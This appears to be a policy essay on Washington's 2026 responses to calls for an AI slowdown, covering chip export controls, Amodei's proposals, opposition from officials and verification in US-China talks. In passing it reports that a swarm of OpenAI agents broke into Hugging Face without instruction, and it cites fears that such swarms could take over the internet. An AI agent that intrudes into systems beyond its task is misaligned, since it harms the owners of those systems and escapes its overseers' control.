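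The administration was already loosening its own controls on chip exports. In April 2025 it had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. About a week before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that sales would resume, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25 per cent share of the revenue. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that chip sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban would hand the market to the Chinese company Huawei. This strategy makes sense if winning means having the largest ecosystem, but it is a strange way to stay as far ahead as possible, because the same chips help Chinese companies train better models.

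In November 2026 the administration tightened a different control, on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. These companies had been able to use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them by renting computing power in data centres abroad. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, estimated that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

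The remote-access rule fits the claim that America cannot give up any of its lead, but the H200 decision does not. By allowing those sales, the administration accepted some risk to the lead in exchange for revenue and influence. It could still argue that a pause would reduce the lead more than selling some older chips would, but that leaves open how much of the lead America should be willing to give up for safety. Export controls could even help make a pause possible. If they lengthened the Chinese lag from six months to nine, America could use the extra three months to test a dangerous system and still be as far ahead as before.

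## Washington's answer when AI companies asked to slow down, 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that the systems could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. They wanted the government's help because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and nearly 1,400 by mid-September.

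On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for an AI slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with him. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters.

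### What Amodei asked for

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with roughly an employee's access, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Such agreements between competitors can violate antitrust law, so he asked Washington for a waiver (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they could find ways to verify it.

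He wanted to negotiate with China while restraining it through tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese distillation of American models. He told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China did not slow down, and his essay did not fully resolve it. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, but the American lead was six or seven months. To delay that long and stay ahead, America would need China to slow down too, or export controls that worked much better than they had so far.

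His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlined a law. According to the Chinese news brief *Anthropic CEO提出AI立法五项原则，称已推迟下一代模型训练至少六周* (每经网, 2026), a government agency or an approved outside body would test frontier models, and the government could block the training or release of any that did not meet safety requirements. If a new model could greatly improve the next generation, its developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for that purpose.

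Amodei called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI would bring great benefits and that people could build it safely. He also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so at some level of danger he too would accept stopping, regardless of what China did.

The waiting period would delay progress much less than a pause of the same length, because a company could continue research with its older models. If researchers worked at 80 per cent of full speed without the new model, they would lose 18 days of progress in a 90-day wait. A country six months ahead could go through ten such waits before a rival working at full speed caught up. At half speed, researchers would lose 45 days each time, and the lead would be gone after four waits. These speeds are invented, but each wait will lose more progress as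 AI does more of the research. The power to block training is closer to a pause, though it would apply to one model at a time.

Anthropic also put some of this into practice. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop stronger ones. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

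### Answers about China

Trump first answered on 13 September at his golf resort in Ireland, where he told reporters that America led China, that he wanted to keep that lead and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen.

Trump was blunter on 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping in Washington. He said America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He thought the people who wanted to slow down were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

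On 15 September the speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said the US could not impose a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China. He thought AI companies could regulate themselves. Around the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the companies should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters reports for both remarks.

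Johnson argued against a unilateral pause, which Amodei had not proposed. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting" training, and he wanted China to join in. Bessent's two aims are compatible with most of Amodei's plan, which also combines duties for the companies with an American lead. The disagreement is over how much of its lead America can give up for safety, and none of the three officials gave a figure in these remarks.

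Trump's claim that America leads "by a lot" works against his conclusion, because a country can slow down more safely the further ahead it is. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei replied similarly in November, saying that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for delays of a few weeks each, but less plausible for a year-long slowdown unless China slows down too.

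### Distrust of the companies and disbelief in the danger

Trump also denied that there was much danger. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reported that he spoke of a "sick conspiracy" against AI on 14 September. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that the fears were "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world. He wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

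If Trump is right to dismiss the danger, China is irrelevant, because America would gain nothing from slowing down even if China did the same. He supported his claim by comparing AI fears to global warming and the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia, but neither comparison is evidence about AI. His administration had also acted on one of the dangers in June 2026, when it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Trump cited his record of stopping AI companies, naming Amodei, as proof that his own supervision was enough.

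The June ban matters for the claim that America cannot pause AI because it showed that the president could quickly stop a leading company. The government had no AI safety law to use, so it relied on export control law. The ban was short and covered only two models. An industry-wide halt to training would go much further and would probably need new legislation.

On 15 September, Vance mainly questioned the AI companies' motives. He found it "a little bit weird" that so many leading companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and said it felt like a "Trojan horse", according to *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026). He accepted that AI carried risks but did not think Americans should be scared. He also said that America had to keep its lead, according to *万斯谈美国AI新动向* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. When Douthat asked him about a pause in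 May 2025, he had responded by asking what China would do. By September 2026, he had returned to the argument he made in Paris, that officials should be suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the fullest case against the companies on 13 September. He said Amodei's call smacked of "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to keep out newer rivals. If the AI companies' unreleased models were frightening, he wrote, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

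Sacks has a point about motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the first essay, and a slowdown agreed by the leading companies could protect their position. Amodei's warning could still be true even if it was self-interested. He also wrote in November that complying with a new safety law should not protect companies from lawsuits, so his plan would not give them the legal protection that Sacks's argument might suggest.

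His advice to slow down voluntarily has the same problem as a unilateral pause. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that do not, and the world may be no safer. That was why the employees wanted tools for slowing the whole frontier, and why Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver. Anthropic's delay shows that one company can slow down alone for six weeks, but not that it could sustain a delay of a year.

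Someone who shares Vance's suspicion of AI companies could still favour a slowdown, as long as the companies did not design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf wanted rules that change companies' incentives.

The White House chose to let AI companies police themselves. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On that occasion, Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House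 unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, so his administration's promises to lead in super intelligence may refer to any kind of AI.

The accord gave Amodei part of what he wanted. He wrote that it advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

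### Congress

Some members of Congress wanted mandatory controls before Amodei's essay. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme. Any developer that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. These provisions are close to the power Amodei proposed 14 months later to block releases.

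Like Amodei, Hawley wants to restrain American and Chinese developers at the same time, and he does not see such controls on American developers as a concession to China. In January 2025 he had introduced another bill, which would ban trade in AI technology with China and stop American companies from doing AI research there.

In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called for a national moratorium on building new AI data centres. This would slow the growth of computing power, but companies could keep training models in existing data centres. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft of a broader federal law, the Great American AI Act, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). By September, Congress was also discussing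 a ban on superintelligent AI, though Garekar found no firm plans and little will to regulate.

The two parties have found it easier to agree on slowing China. In February 2026 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, said she and the Republican Jim Banks would introduce a bill to ban sales of certain AI chips to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). In his November essay, Amodei backed three other measures for the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in chip exports to countries such as China. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips abroad.

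The politics may be changing. 凤凰网 reported that Democrats were using Trump's resistance to regulation against him in the midterm campaign, and that Barack Obama had privately urged party leaders to put AI regulation at the centre of their agenda. At the end of November, Lotz saw growing demands for restrictions and expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon. Amodei's new proposals still had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review on 1 December.

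### Trump's talks with Xi

A coordinated slowdown would answer the objection that America would be stopping alone. Trump had several chances to propose one, including his meetings with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda before the September meeting.

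The Washington summit produced little on AI. "We didn't spend that much time talking about it," Trump said afterwards. The White House announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel does not limit what either country may build, but it could help in an emergency, for instance if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other and the victim had to decide whether this was an act of war.

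Trump said he "would rather not integrate", because a country that is ahead does not "open it up" to its rival. That is a good reason not to share technology but a weaker one to reject a slowdown, which would not require America to give China its models or methods. Inspections might expose some secrets, but negotiators could try to limit what inspectors see.

Trump returned to China in November and discussed superintelligence in a live Fox News interview from Shenzhen on the 18th. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) presented the interview as "a message of American resurgence". At the end of the month, Amodei praised the administration's diplomacy, mentioning the incident channel and its encouragement of further cooperation.

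### What an agreement would need

In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Anton Leicht and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, set out what a slowdown would require. Leicht thought the companies would first have to agree whether to limit their models' abilities, the computing power they used or the share of it that went into developing new systems. They would then need a way to check compliance. Finally, the government would have to remove legal barriers, impose the limits on any company that refused to join and extend the arrangement abroad.

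Some limits are harder to verify than others. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are difficult to hide, so inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding out whether one is running. They would find it much harder to tell whether its chips were serving customers or training a new model. Amodei's waiting period is harder still to check, because a company could use a finished model in its own research without any outward sign. An inspector would need to see internal logs and probably talk to staff.

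This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verification. American companies might accept them from an independent group such as METR, which tests AI systems. It is hard to imagine Beijing giving foreigners the same access, or Washington letting Chinese inspectors into Anthropic. Each country could appoint its own evaluators, but then the other would have to trust their reports. Singer called the science of verification "nascent" and said nobody yet knew what was technically possible. That supports the employees' request for research into verification tools, but it does not show that an agreement is impossible, because neither government has seriously tried to build those tools.

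### Signs from Beijing

China's first reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China had also called the proposal a "Cold War tactic".

Two days later the Global Times quoted Chinese experts who thought that Amodei and the officials opposing him both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, argued that American companies were calling for a slowdown because Chinese models were catching up. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," Ma said. Anthropic's later delay is some evidence against this, although it was short and the company chose it for its own reasons. The charge of containment is harder to dismiss, because Amodei asked China to slow down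 while also asking Washington to cut off more of China's chip supply. Beijing could see that as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. Washington might get further if it offered to relax some controls in return for inspections, but Amodei does not want to relax the controls.

Other Chinese statements were more open. Xi has said that AI must develop under human control. On 26 September the foreign ministry said that all parties could "strengthen exchanges, discuss in-depth and seek consensus".

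These statements do not commit China to anything, but they leave room for talks. Singer thought Beijing's rejection reflected its rivalry with America and might soften once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. But even a government that fears losing control of AI could refuse to let foreigners inspect its data centres. American officials could find out whether China would accept inspections by proposing a specific limit and a way to verify it.
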